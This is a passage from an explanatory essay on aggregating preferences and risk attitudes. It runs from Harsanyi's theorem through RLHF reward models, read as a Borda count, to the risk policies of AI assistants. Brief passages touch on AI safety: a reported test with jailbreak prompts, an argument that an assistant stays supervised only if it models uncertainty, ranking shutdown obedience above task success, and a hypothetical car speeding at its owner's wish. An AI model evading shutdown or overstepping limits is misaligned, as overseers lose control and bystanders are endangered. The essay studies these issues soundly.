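The planner must then rank lotteries by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ. The third assumption is a weak form of the Pareto principle, which requires the planner to follow unanimous preferences. If she also follows any preference that nobody opposes, all the weights can be positive.

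To see why, suppose that Ann and Ben are the only people. Each lottery gives each of them an expected utility, so we can plot the lottery as a point on a graph. If two lotteries share a point, Ann and Ben are both indifferent between them, so the planner must give both lotteries the same score. Her score for a lottery therefore depends only on its point.

If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, Ann's expected utility for this mixture is halfway between her expected utilities for the two lotteries, and so is Ben's. The mixture therefore lies midway between the two lotteries on the graph. The planner also obeys expected utility, so her score for the mixture is halfway between her scores for the two lotteries. The same reasoning works for any other proportions, so her score changes at a constant rate along every straight line on the graph. Plotted as a height above the graph, her score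 forms a plane, whose equation is a weighted sum of Ann's and Ben's expected utilities plus a constant.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Each person's utility scale has an arbitrary unit, so "equal weights" means nothing until somebody fixes the units. A common convention gives everyone's worst outcome a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. But this treats a person who would be mildly pleased by her best outcome the same as one whose life depends on getting hers.

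*Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* presents a version of the theorem with an impartiality axiom, which makes the planner indifferent to people swapping places. That version assumes from the start that we can compare one person's welfare with another's.

Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, also mention a dispute over whether the theorem supports utilitarianism, since it only establishes a mathematical form. Ann's utility for money may flatten out because extra money does her less good, or because she dislikes risk. Her choices among lotteries look the same in both cases, but a utilitarian would want to know which explanation is correct.

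### A coin toss that nobody wants

The proof uses the independence axiom for Ann and Ben as well as for the planner. Suppose instead that both value money in proportion to its amount but treat a chance of one half as 0.42, as Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula implies. The planner can toss a coin that gives one of them $100 and the other nothing, or give each of them $45.

| Option | Ann's score | Ben's score | Sum of their scores | Sum of their expected utilities |
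|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 42 | 42 | 84 | 100 |
| $45 each | 45 | 45 | 90 | 90 |

Ann and Ben both prefer the $45. A planner who adds up their expected utilities tosses the coin, against their unanimous preference.

She could instead add up Ann's and Ben's own scores, which favours giving them $45 each. But by that measure, $100 for one of them and nothing for the other scores 100, whoever gets the money. She would therefore refuse to toss the coin even though she thinks both possible results are better than $45 each.

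A planner who dislikes inequality can avoid this problem by ranking $45 each above $100 for one person. She still has a problem when a choice affects only Ann. With the 1992 weights, Ann prefers a certain $45 to a 50% chance of $100, but she prefers a 10% chance of $100 (score 18.6) to a 20% chance of $45 (score 11.7). If Ben gets nothing in every case, he is indifferent. A planner who sides with Ann whenever nobody objects must make both of Ann's choices, which together violate independence. So the planner has to overrule Ann at least once or give up expected utility.

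The toss is worth $50 on average to each person, and over hundreds of such tosses both would almost certainly average more than $45 per toss. Overruling people is easier to defend if they have misjudged these odds than if they understand them and want the guarantee anyway.

### Diamond's objection

A planner may also have a reason to violate independence even if everyone she serves obeys it. Diamond (1967) raised the problem of fairness in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on Harsanyi's paper. In his example, as Epstein and Segal describe it, a government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, and is indifferent about which of them gets it. Under independence, it must also be indifferent between giving the good to the first citizen and tossing a coin for it. Many people prefer the coin toss because it gives both citizens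 a chance, as Machina's mother did with her children's treat.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that planners are not exempt from the sure-thing principle. Whatever method the government uses to decide, exactly one citizen gets the good. According to Epstein and Segal, he argued that giving artificial randomisation a moral role would lead to highly counterintuitive policies.

Epstein and Segal side with Diamond and replace independence with two other axioms for the planner. Both apply when she is indifferent between two lotteries:

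- A mixture that gives the first lottery a 1/3 chance and the second a 2/3 chance is as good as the same mixture with the chances swapped, and likewise for other proportions.
- If some people prefer the first lottery and others prefer the second, an even mixture of the two is strictly better than either.

With a strong Pareto condition, continuity and individuals who obey expected utility, these axioms force the planner to maximise a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. A simple example is

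W = U₁ + U₂ + U₁U₂.

If getting the good is worth 1 and not getting it is worth 0, giving it to one citizen outright scores 1. Tossing a coin for it gives each citizen an expected utility of ½ and scores 1.25.

The same formula helps to explain Harsanyi's worry. Suppose the toss takes so long that the good loses 15% of its value. Each citizen's expected utility is then 0.425, and the toss scores about 1.03, so the planner still prefers it. Yet the winner gets less than the planner could have given that citizen directly, and the loser still gets nothing. Diamond's supporters have to say that the chance the loser had was worth this loss of value. If the citizens care about having had a chance, the planner could count that as part of the outcome, as in Broome's account of the mother's choices. Harsanyi's weighted sum could then favour the toss.

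### A duel that both sides want

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everybody agrees on the probabilities. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives an example in which people disagree. Two gentlemen are considering a duel to the death. Each gives winning a utility of 1, no duel 0, and losing −5, so each wants to fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6. If each believes he has an 85% chance, the duel has an expected utility of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 for each man, and both want to fight.

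By the Pareto principle, the planner should prefer the duel. But one man will win and the other will die, so their utilities will add up to −4 whoever wins. If the planner weights the two men's utilities equally, no single probability of the first man winning makes the duel better than no duel.

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser (1979) and Philippe Mongin (1995) proved that such conflicts are general. They assumed that each person and the planner maximise expected utility with their own probabilities, as in Savage's theory, and that the planner follows every unanimous preference. If people differ enough in both utilities and probabilities, the planner can satisfy these conditions only by copying one person's preferences.

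Adding up the duellists' own expected utilities gives 0.20 in favour of the duel. This sum weights each man's utility at 85% if he wins and 15% if he loses, so the planner in effect cares almost six times as much about whoever wins. Savage's theory doesn't allow this, because the value of an outcome must be the same in every state of the world.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, blames the Pareto principle. A preference by itself gives the planner little reason to act. For example, a smoker may prefer to keep smoking even though stopping would be better for her overall. The planner also has to consider people's reasons. The duellists' reasons contradict each other, so the planner can't accept both, and Mongin calls their agreement "spurious unanimity".

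His argument doesn't apply to the coin toss, because Ann and Ben choose the $45 for the same reason. Both give an even chance a weight of less than one half. To overrule them, the planner has to claim that this is a bad reason.

### Following agreement only on shared beliefs

Gilboa and colleagues restrict the Pareto principle to options whose outcomes have probabilities that everyone agrees on. If all individuals are indifferent between two such options, the planner must be too. They assume that everyone, including the planner, maximises expected utility in Savage's sense. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the planner's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions and her probabilities are a weighted sum of their probabilities, with probability weights that add up to one.

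A condition about shared beliefs also determines what the planner believes when people disagree. The proof starts with an event that everyone considers exactly 50% likely. Each person is then indifferent between a bet that gives x if the event happens and y if it doesn't, and the same bet with x and y swapped. The planner must be indifferent too, so she must also consider the event 50% likely. The rest of the proof extends this to events whose probability people disagree about.

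With equal weights, the planner gives the first duellist a 50% chance of winning. The average utility is −2 whoever wins, so she prefers no duel. Gilboa and colleagues say only that the men's agreement doesn't justify the duel, not that she should forbid it. Their theorem doesn't fix the weights, and some could be zero or even negative unless the planner accepts further conditions.

*Bayesian social aggregation (2024)* describes an objection that Mongin and Marcus Pivato call complementary ignorance, in which people agree on a probability only because each lacks information that another has. For example, suppose two coins have landed, and Ann has seen only the first and Ben only the second. Both think there is a 50% chance that the coins match, so both would rather take a bet that pays them $100 each if the coins match than receive $45 each for certain. If one coin shows heads and the other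 tails, their combined information shows that the bet will pay nothing. Under the restricted condition, the planner must still follow their shared preference for the bet.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose a different restriction in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. They argue that tastes can't be wrong but beliefs can, and they count a unanimous preference only if some single belief could justify it for everyone. The duel fails this test because the first man needs his chance of winning to be above 5/6, while the second needs the first man's chance to be below 1/6. Nobody has to actually hold the single belief, so the test accepts some agreements between people who disagree about the odds. Billot and Qu (2021), in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, restrict unanimity to beliefs that society can consider reasonable, and prove that this is equivalent to averaging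 utilities and beliefs separately.

### People who dislike unknown odds

All of these solutions rely on people having precise probabilities. Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2007), in *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty*, ask what happens if people dislike ambiguity, as many participants in Ellsberg's experiments do. They assume the following:

- Everyone, including the planner, has a complete, transitive and continuous ranking.
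- There is a set of simple options, such as lotteries with known odds, on which everyone obeys independence. Mixing one of these into two uncertain bets, in the same proportion, never changes how a person ranks the bets.
- If one simple option is better than another, replacing the worse with the better in one event never makes a bet worse.
- People's tastes differ enough that, for each person, some pair of simple options matters only to her.
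- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the planner.

The planner's score must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' scores, and if two or more people have positive weights, all of them must be neutral towards ambiguity. So an ambiguity-averse person either determines the planner's preferences alone or has zero weight. This is true even if everyone has the same beliefs, so restricting the Pareto principle to shared beliefs doesn't avoid the problem.

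In an example adapted from theirs, a ball drawn from an urn decides who gets a prize, Ann if it is red and Ben if it is black. They know nothing about the mix of colours and, following the maxmin rule, judge each option by its worst case. Ann's worst case is an urn with no red balls and Ben's is one with no black balls, so both value the draw at 0. They would both prefer a lottery with known odds that gives each of them a 40% chance of winning and leaves a 20% chance that nobody wins.

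The planner gives Ann and Ben equal weight, so she values the prize at ½ whichever of them wins it. The urn always produces a winner, so she values the draw at ½ even if she, like them, judges by worst cases. She values the known lottery at only 0.4 because it may produce no winner. She therefore chooses the urn even though Ann and Ben both prefer the lottery, just as a planner who sums expected utilities chooses the coin toss.

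Ann and Ben have identical information and consider the same mixtures possible, so their agreement isn't spurious in the duellists' sense. A critic could still say they are acting on contradictory fears, since the urn can't be both all red and all black. That criticism applies more to maxmin than to the smooth model, in which a person considers all the mixtures together. But Gajdos and colleagues construct a similar conflict for two people who follow the smooth model, give the relevant event the same probability of one half, and have the same attitude to ambiguity.

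The planner can avoid the conflict by using a weighted sum if everyone ranks the simple options identically and people differ only in how they bet on uncertain events. She could also give each option the lowest score anyone gives it, which respects unanimity, but it is unclear which other axioms this rule satisfies. Or she could keep the weighted sum of individual scores and let her preferences violate a weak form of the sure-thing principle. She would then value the urn at 0, although she values both of its possible results at ½. As in the coin toss, she could no longer assume that an option with better results in every state is better.

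*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions (2025)* finds a related impossibility for people who leave some options unranked because their probabilities are imprecise. Using a counterpart of the Pareto principle for such people, it shows that the planner can't respect their tastes even if they all have the same set of probabilities.

### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

Engineers who train chatbots pool comparisons from many raters, usually without choosing weights for them, and fit one Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a single reward. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show that this procedure amounts to a voting rule.

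Their opening example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that reading about the grants lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 20 for the other 20%. Mentioning the grants then raises average utility by 3.2, but 80% of comparisons favour answers that omit them, so the model learns to leave them out.

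Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with more than two answers, the learned reward ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that each answer wins against the others. The reward doesn't simply follow the majority here either, as Xing's example of inattentive raters showed. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a model flexible enough to give any answer any reward. The best-fitting rewards make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, apart from a small technical adjustment. Since a higher reward means more predicted wins, the answer with the most wins gets the highest reward.

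Suppose that the raters form two groups with these utilities for three answers:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of raters | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 40% of raters | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average utility | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Total wins (100 comparisons per pair) | 120 | 140 | 40 |

A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 100 to 0. In every pair, the majority chooses the answer with the higher average utility. But B has the most wins in total, so the model gives it a reward about 0.3 higher than A's. If the engineers had left C out, A would have had the higher reward, so the learned ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers the engineers include. Unlike Xing's raters, these raters notice everything and differ only in which answers they prefer.

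No other way of processing the comparisons can reliably recover the average utilities. If the second group's utility for B were 20 instead of 2, the raters would make the same choices, but B would have the highest average utility, at 8.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that every method using only comparisons ranks some options wrongly in some cases. Comparisons don't measure how much an answer matters to each person, which the planner in Harsanyi's theorem also needs to know.

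The learned ranking does match average utility if people's departures from the average behave like independent random noise with the same distribution for every answer. This might be true of careless errors, but not of the Pell Grant example, where one piece of information matters a lot to a particular group.

In effect, the Borda count replaces each person's utility for an answer with the share of other answers they rank below it, which reduces the influence of strong preferences. This hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

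Raters can also gain by lying. If the 60% group in the table pretended to prefer C to B, the totals would become 120 wins for A, 80 for B and 100 for C. Their favourite answer, A, would then get the highest reward.

### Keeping track of disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should estimate a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide distribution indicates that raters may disagree or judge by different standards. To test this, they used a public dataset in which half of the comparisons asked which answer was more helpful and half asked which was less harmful, and they gave the model no labels to distinguish the two. They then measured how much of the variation in scores the answers explained. The result was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the combined data. The lower value for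 the combined data shows that the method detected the mix of standards.

They then used "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to bypass chatbots' safeguards, to check how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. They also measured how often each model's scores matched raters' judgments of which answer was more helpful. The cautious versions used the 1st percentile of each answer's distribution as its score.

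| Reward model trained on the combined data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell-curve distribution | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell-curve distribution, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Flexible distribution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Flexible distribution, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Estimating a distribution didn't help by itself, but the cautious scores reduced the preference for harmful answers considerably, with a small loss in helpfulness compared with the standard model. These results are for the reward models' scores, not the behaviour of chatbots trained on them. The cautious score also penalises any answer that divides raters. This works well when an answer is helpful but harmful, but it could also penalise information about Pell Grants.

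Engineers could use a different voting rule, such as one that chooses the answer that beats every other answer head to head. That rule would choose A in the example above, but it would still leave out the Pell Grants, and sometimes no answer beats all the others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) treats social choice, incentives for raters, and aggregation methods that take account of the axioms as separate topics within RLHF.

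*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects matching an AI system to the combined preferences of humanity. It argues that a system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. A standard for college advisers could require them to mention financial aid regardless of how the majority votes. But people who disagree about the standards would still need a way to choose them, and they could gain by misrepresenting what they want, as raters can.

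## The attitude to risk of a system that acts for others

Suppose an assistant that manages people's money can accept a bet on a coin toss for a user, who would win $200 on heads and lose $100 on tails. She values money in proportion to its amount but counts a loss 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain, so the bet is worth ½ × 200 − ½ × 2.25 × 100 = −12.5 to her, and she would refuse it.

Now suppose the assistant faces 1,000 independent tosses for users like her. If it accepts them all, the users will gain $50,000 between them on average, with a standard deviation of about $4,700. The chance that they lose money overall is less than one in a trillion trillion. Whether they would agree to this depends on how they divide the results:

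| Who gets the results | Likely outcome | Would they agree beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| One user takes all 1,000 tosses | She gains about $50,000 | Yes |
| 1,000 users share the total equally | Each gains about $50 | Yes |
| 1,000 users take one toss each and keep the result | About 500 win $200 and 500 lose $100 | No |

A user would accept as few as two tosses if she considered them together. She would have a 1/4 chance of winning $400, a 1/2 chance of winning $100 and a 1/4 chance of losing $200, which is worth 37.5 to her. An assistant that refuses her tosses one at a time can therefore leave her worse off by her own standards. But when each user takes a single toss and keeps the result, the other 999 users' tosses give her no reason to accept her own.

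### The moral proxy problem

A system that can't be morally responsible for its choices makes them on behalf of a person or group. It might act for the individual who would otherwise face the choice, such as the owner of a self-driving car, or for the designers and regulators who control thousands of such choices at once. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls the question of whom the system represents the "moral proxy problem".

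In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre must send its team to one of two accidents. The team will certainly save one person at the first, and at the second it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. Thoma thinks that many human coordinators would save the one person for certain, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. But if a designer has to settle 100 such choices in advance, always choosing the first accident saves 100 people, while always choosing the second saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. The cautious policy then looks unreasonable. Thoma concludes that systems acting for individuals must sometimes be risk averse, while systems acting for designers should be risk neutral in each choice.

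The designer's argument works only if the risky policy has a clear advantage and there are many independent choices. Thoma also considers a version in which the team has only a 34% chance of saving three people. Over 100 rescues, the risky policy then has about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than the cautious one, and it would take about 27,000 rescues to bring that chance down to 1%. The choices may also not be independent, because copies of the same software may make the same mistakes. If every pair of the 1,000 coin tosses had a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the total would be about $48,000 instead of $4,700.

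The rescue case also supports risk neutrality better than the coin toss does. Suppose there is one person to save at the first accident and three at the second, and nobody knows beforehand which of the four she will be. Each person's chance of rescue is 1/4 under the cautious policy and 3/8 under the risky one. Since she will either live or die, even a very cautious person should prefer the higher chance. The coordinator's caution concerns the number of people saved, but each victim has only her own life at stake. In the coin toss, the people who object to the risk would bear it themselves.

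### An expected-utility objective

A designer could treat the users' loss aversion as an error and have the assistant maximise expected utility. If utility is proportional to money, the assistant accepts every toss. Thoma points out that maximising expected utility is already the standard approach, and that it makes a system risk neutral about how well it achieves its goals.

The best argument for this objective is that users as a group will almost certainly be richer. The assistant will also treat a toss the same way whether it comes alone or with 999 others. It remains unclear whether loss aversion is an error, because the experiments that tested whether other violations were mistakes either left it out or gave conflicting results about it.

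A theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin shows why a system cannot respect the user's refusal within expected-utility theory by giving her a utility function that flattens out as she gets richer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, an expected-utility maximiser who refuses, at every level of wealth, an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount at all.

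By the same reasoning, if she refuses the $200 toss at every level of wealth, the value of an extra dollar must fall by at least half each time she becomes $300 richer. No gain, however large, would then add as much to her utility as losing $500 would take away. An assistant with this utility function would refuse an even chance of losing $500 or winning a billion, a bet she would happily accept.

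So the assistant has to accept the toss for her. If it lands tails, she loses $100 on a bet she would have refused, and the winners don't compensate her. This is the strongest objection to the expected-utility objective. Thoma adds that it seems unfair to hold users responsible for choices that make sense only from the designer's perspective.

When the stakes are money, the designer can meet this objection by refunding every loss in exchange for half of every win. Each user then has an even chance of $100 or nothing, which she would accept. The designer breaks even on average, with a standard deviation of about $3,200. No such arrangement can compensate someone who dies because the rescue team went elsewhere.

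### Keeping the user's caution

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may give more weight to what happens if things go badly. In her risk-weighted expected utility theory, we list a gamble's outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ, and score it as

REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(chance of at least xᵢ) × [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)],

where the sum runs from i = 2 to n. The person is sure of getting at least the worst outcome, so it counts in full. The risk function r determines how much each possible improvement on it counts. It rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1, and a cautious person's r lies below the probability in between. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility.

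Suppose r(p) = p². The score is then the average result the person would get by playing the gamble twice and keeping the worse outcome. For the coin toss it is −100 + ¼ × 300 = −25, so she refuses. Three tosses considered together score about 9 and 1,000 tosses score about 47,300, so she accepts both. If the utility of nothing is set at 0, she also gives Allais's answers when the utility of $5 million is between 1.21 and 2.99 times that of $1 million. Buchak's theory can therefore justify both refusing one toss and accepting many. The designer still has to decide how many tosses the assistant considers together.

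The formula resembles cumulative prospect theory, but it has no reference point and so doesn't preserve loss aversion. If we add $100 to every outcome, the choice becomes one between a certain $100 and an even chance of $300 or nothing. The user with the loss weight of 2.25 now takes the gamble, because nothing counts as a loss. Someone with r(p) = p² still refuses it, because the gamble scores 75 and the certain $100 scores 100. An assistant that has seen only the original refusal can't tell these two people apart.

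In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a report funded by OpenAI, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) ask when a system should match its user's attitude to risk. They distinguish a proxy agent, which represents the user and should choose as she would, from an off-the-shelf tool, whose developer sets its risk profile. The user picks such a tool from a menu, as an investor picks a fund.

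The choice between these roles depends partly on why the person avoids risk. Suppose a financial adviser secretly bets a cautious client's retirement savings on a long shot, and it pays off. The adviser has harmed her if she minds the risk itself, even though she is now richer, but not if she avoids risk only to protect her money.

A proxy agent refuses the tosses, so nobody loses $100 on a bet she didn't want, but its users together give up an expected gain of $50,000. The case for matching users' attitudes to risk is strong here because the person who would bear the loss decides whether to risk it.

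Matching is harder when a user's attitudes conflict over time. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite hypothetical portfolios published by the investment firm Charles Schwab. Between 1970 and 2014, $10,000 would have grown to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio and $892,000 in an aggressive one. The aggressive portfolio's maximum loss would have been 44%, compared with 14% for the conservative one. A client may fear both losing money this year and being poor in retirement, and the assistant can't fully defer to both fears. Deference can also endanger other people. A self-driving car whose owner is terrified of being late might drive 30 miles per hour over the limit to get her there on time.

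If the assistant doesn't know the user's attitude to risk, Buchak recommends assuming the most cautious attitude within reason. For example, a carpool driver who finds that the seatbelts don't work needs the passengers' permission to drive anyway, but he doesn't need their permission to stop and fix them, even if that makes everyone late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that missing out on a gain can also harm someone. An overcautious financial planner deprives clients of money they might have had, and Clatterbuck and colleagues see no reason why that should matter much less than losing money the clients already have. They think Buchak's rule already assumes a strong aversion to risk.

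The assistant also has to measure the user's attitude to risk, and this user is close to the borderline. She would accept the toss if her loss weight were just under 2 instead of 2.25. Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that anyone can fit a formula this precisely, because people's choices between hypothetical lotteries vary with the method and the context. They consider people's general descriptions of their attitude to risk more reliable, and suggest using them to sort users into broad categories. Those categories may be good enough for choosing a pension fund, but they won't settle a choice as close as this one.

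### Leaving some options unranked

An assistant that can't determine a user's loss weight could keep a range of possible weights. If her weight is λ, the toss is worth 100 − 50λ to her. As λ goes from 1 to 2.25, that value falls from 50 to −12.5, so the assistant leaves accepting and refusing the toss unranked.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two rules for choosing in such cases. E-admissibility permits an option if it is best under at least one member of the set. Maximality permits an option unless some single alternative is better under every member. Both rules permit the assistant to accept or refuse the toss.

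E-admissibility and maximality can give different results when a compromise is available. Suppose the assistant can also pay $1 to take a half-sized toss, which wins $100 or loses $50. This option is not the best under any weight, so E-admissibility rules it out. But it beats refusing when λ is below 1.96 and beats the full toss when λ is above 2.04, so maximality permits it. A designer who wants the assistant to be able to hedge has a reason to prefer maximality.

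Neither rule determines whether the assistant should accept the original toss, but the assistant can ask the user. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study an assistant that can act, defer to a human or do nothing. They prove that the assistant will remain under the supervision of a human with limited rationality only if it represents its own uncertainty about what she wants.

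The coin toss illustrates the value of asking. Suppose the assistant thinks the user's loss weight is equally likely to be 1 or 2.25. Accepting the toss without asking is worth 18.75 on average. Asking is worth 25, because she will accept if the toss is worth 50 to her and refuse if it is worth −12.5. Asking is still better if she answers wrongly less than 20% of the time and being asked has no downside for her. An assistant that was certain her weight was 1, and that any refusal was a mistake, would have no reason to ask.

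Benavoli and colleagues also argue that some apparent irrationality comes from forcing people to choose. A rater who finds two answers incomparable may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A system built on the assumption that she can always rank them will classify her choices as inconsistent, even though she had no preference.

The main objection to an incomplete ranking is that it fails when the system most needs guidance, since a car about to crash has no time to consult its owner. If the assistant has time to ask 1,000 users about their tosses, they will all refuse, and the group will again miss out on $50,000. Someone also has to set the range of weights, and a wide enough range permits almost any choice.

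Benavoli and colleagues also propose giving some instructions absolute priority, which violates the continuity axiom. Each option gets a list of utilities. The system compares the first entries and uses later ones only to break ties. If obeying a shutdown command comes first, no amount of success at a task can justify evading the command. A user could likewise tell her assistant never to gamble with her money, and it would then refuse any gamble, however large the prize.

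Giving a rule absolute priority works well for clear commands but badly for uncertain harms. An assistant that put avoiding any chance of a loss above all else would turn down an almost certain million dollars because of a one-in-a-billion chance of losing one dollar.

### Should the system be consistent when its users are not?

Writers on AI safety have debated this question for years, often on forums such as LessWrong. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, researchers have traditionally assumed that advanced systems will maximise expected utility, partly because a system that violates the axioms could be exploited.

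An assistant with an incomplete ranking seems easy to exploit. Suppose it holds $1 for the user, and a trader offers the $200 toss in exchange. The assistant ranks neither above the other, so it may accept. The trader then offers to take back the toss and give nothing in return. If the assistant doesn't rank the toss above having nothing, it may accept again, which would leave the user a dollar poorer.

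The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that this argument depends on how the assistant is allowed to choose across a series of offers. The assistant can protect itself by never accepting an option worse than one it turned down earlier. It gave up $1 for the toss, so it must refuse to exchange the toss for $0. This rule prevents the exploitation without completing the ranking, but the assistant has to remember its past offers.

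Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also question how much we could learn from a system's consistency. Almost any behaviour, including doing nothing, maximises some utility function, so we can predict little about what a system will do from the axioms alone. They suggest building tools that are consistent within a task but don't rank everything across all tasks. For example, a route planner can trade minutes against fuel without ranking the ways a person could divide their life between work and family.

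Consistency also doesn't determine whose attitude to risk a system should adopt. An assistant could consistently accept every toss or refuse every toss. According to the abstract of Thoma's seminar talk *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Global Priorities Institute), people tend to have inconsistent attitudes to small and large stakes. This violates expected-utility theory, but the theory doesn't specify which attitude they should change. In Thoma's cases, nobody is inconsistent, because the cautious individual never faces the combined choice that the designer faces.

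When a single user faces many tosses, the assistant has a better reason to be more consistent than she is. If it knows that two tosses are coming, it can serve her by considering them together, without deciding whether loss aversion is rational.

### Norms for the role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the other proposals' shared assumption that a system should be built around its users' preferences. According to IEAI (2026), a brief from the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich, most AI systems in wide use still rely on this assumption.

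They object that preferences aren't basic, because people construct them from reasons and values, which may conflict and carry different weight in different settings. A user who refuses one toss and accepts two has no single attitude to tosses for an assistant to match. They propose negotiating standards for each role instead, so the question becomes what a good assistant should do.

This gives a natural answer to the moral proxy problem, because roles already differ in who bears the loss. The manager of a shared fund could accept all 1,000 tosses, since the investors have agreed to divide the total. A personal adviser whose clients keep their own results could be required to get each client's consent first. Their duties differ because they have made different promises, even though the gamble is the same and their clients may be equally cautious.

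But norms seldom quantify acceptable risk. A duty to take reasonable care doesn't settle whether a rescue centre should accept a 34% chance of saving three people instead of saving one for certain. Whoever writes the standard has to decide how much caution is reasonable, and will probably have to consult people's attitudes to risk or calculate expected results, as the other proposals do.

Norms borrowed from human roles may also be wrong for a system that makes far more decisions than any person. In another of Thoma's examples, a self-driving car approaches someone stumbling at the roadside. Staying in its lane has a 0.3% chance of killing that person, and changing lanes has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills two people in another car. A human driver could defensibly stay in the lane to rule out killing two people. But over 100,000 such cases, staying in the lane kills 300 people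 on average and changing lanes kills 200.

A standard copied from careful human drivers would therefore lead to about 100 more deaths. The owner's attitude to risk can't justify those deaths either, because in Thoma's example she is safe whatever the car does. The pedestrians and the people in the other cars bear the whole risk, and they had no say in how she set up her car.
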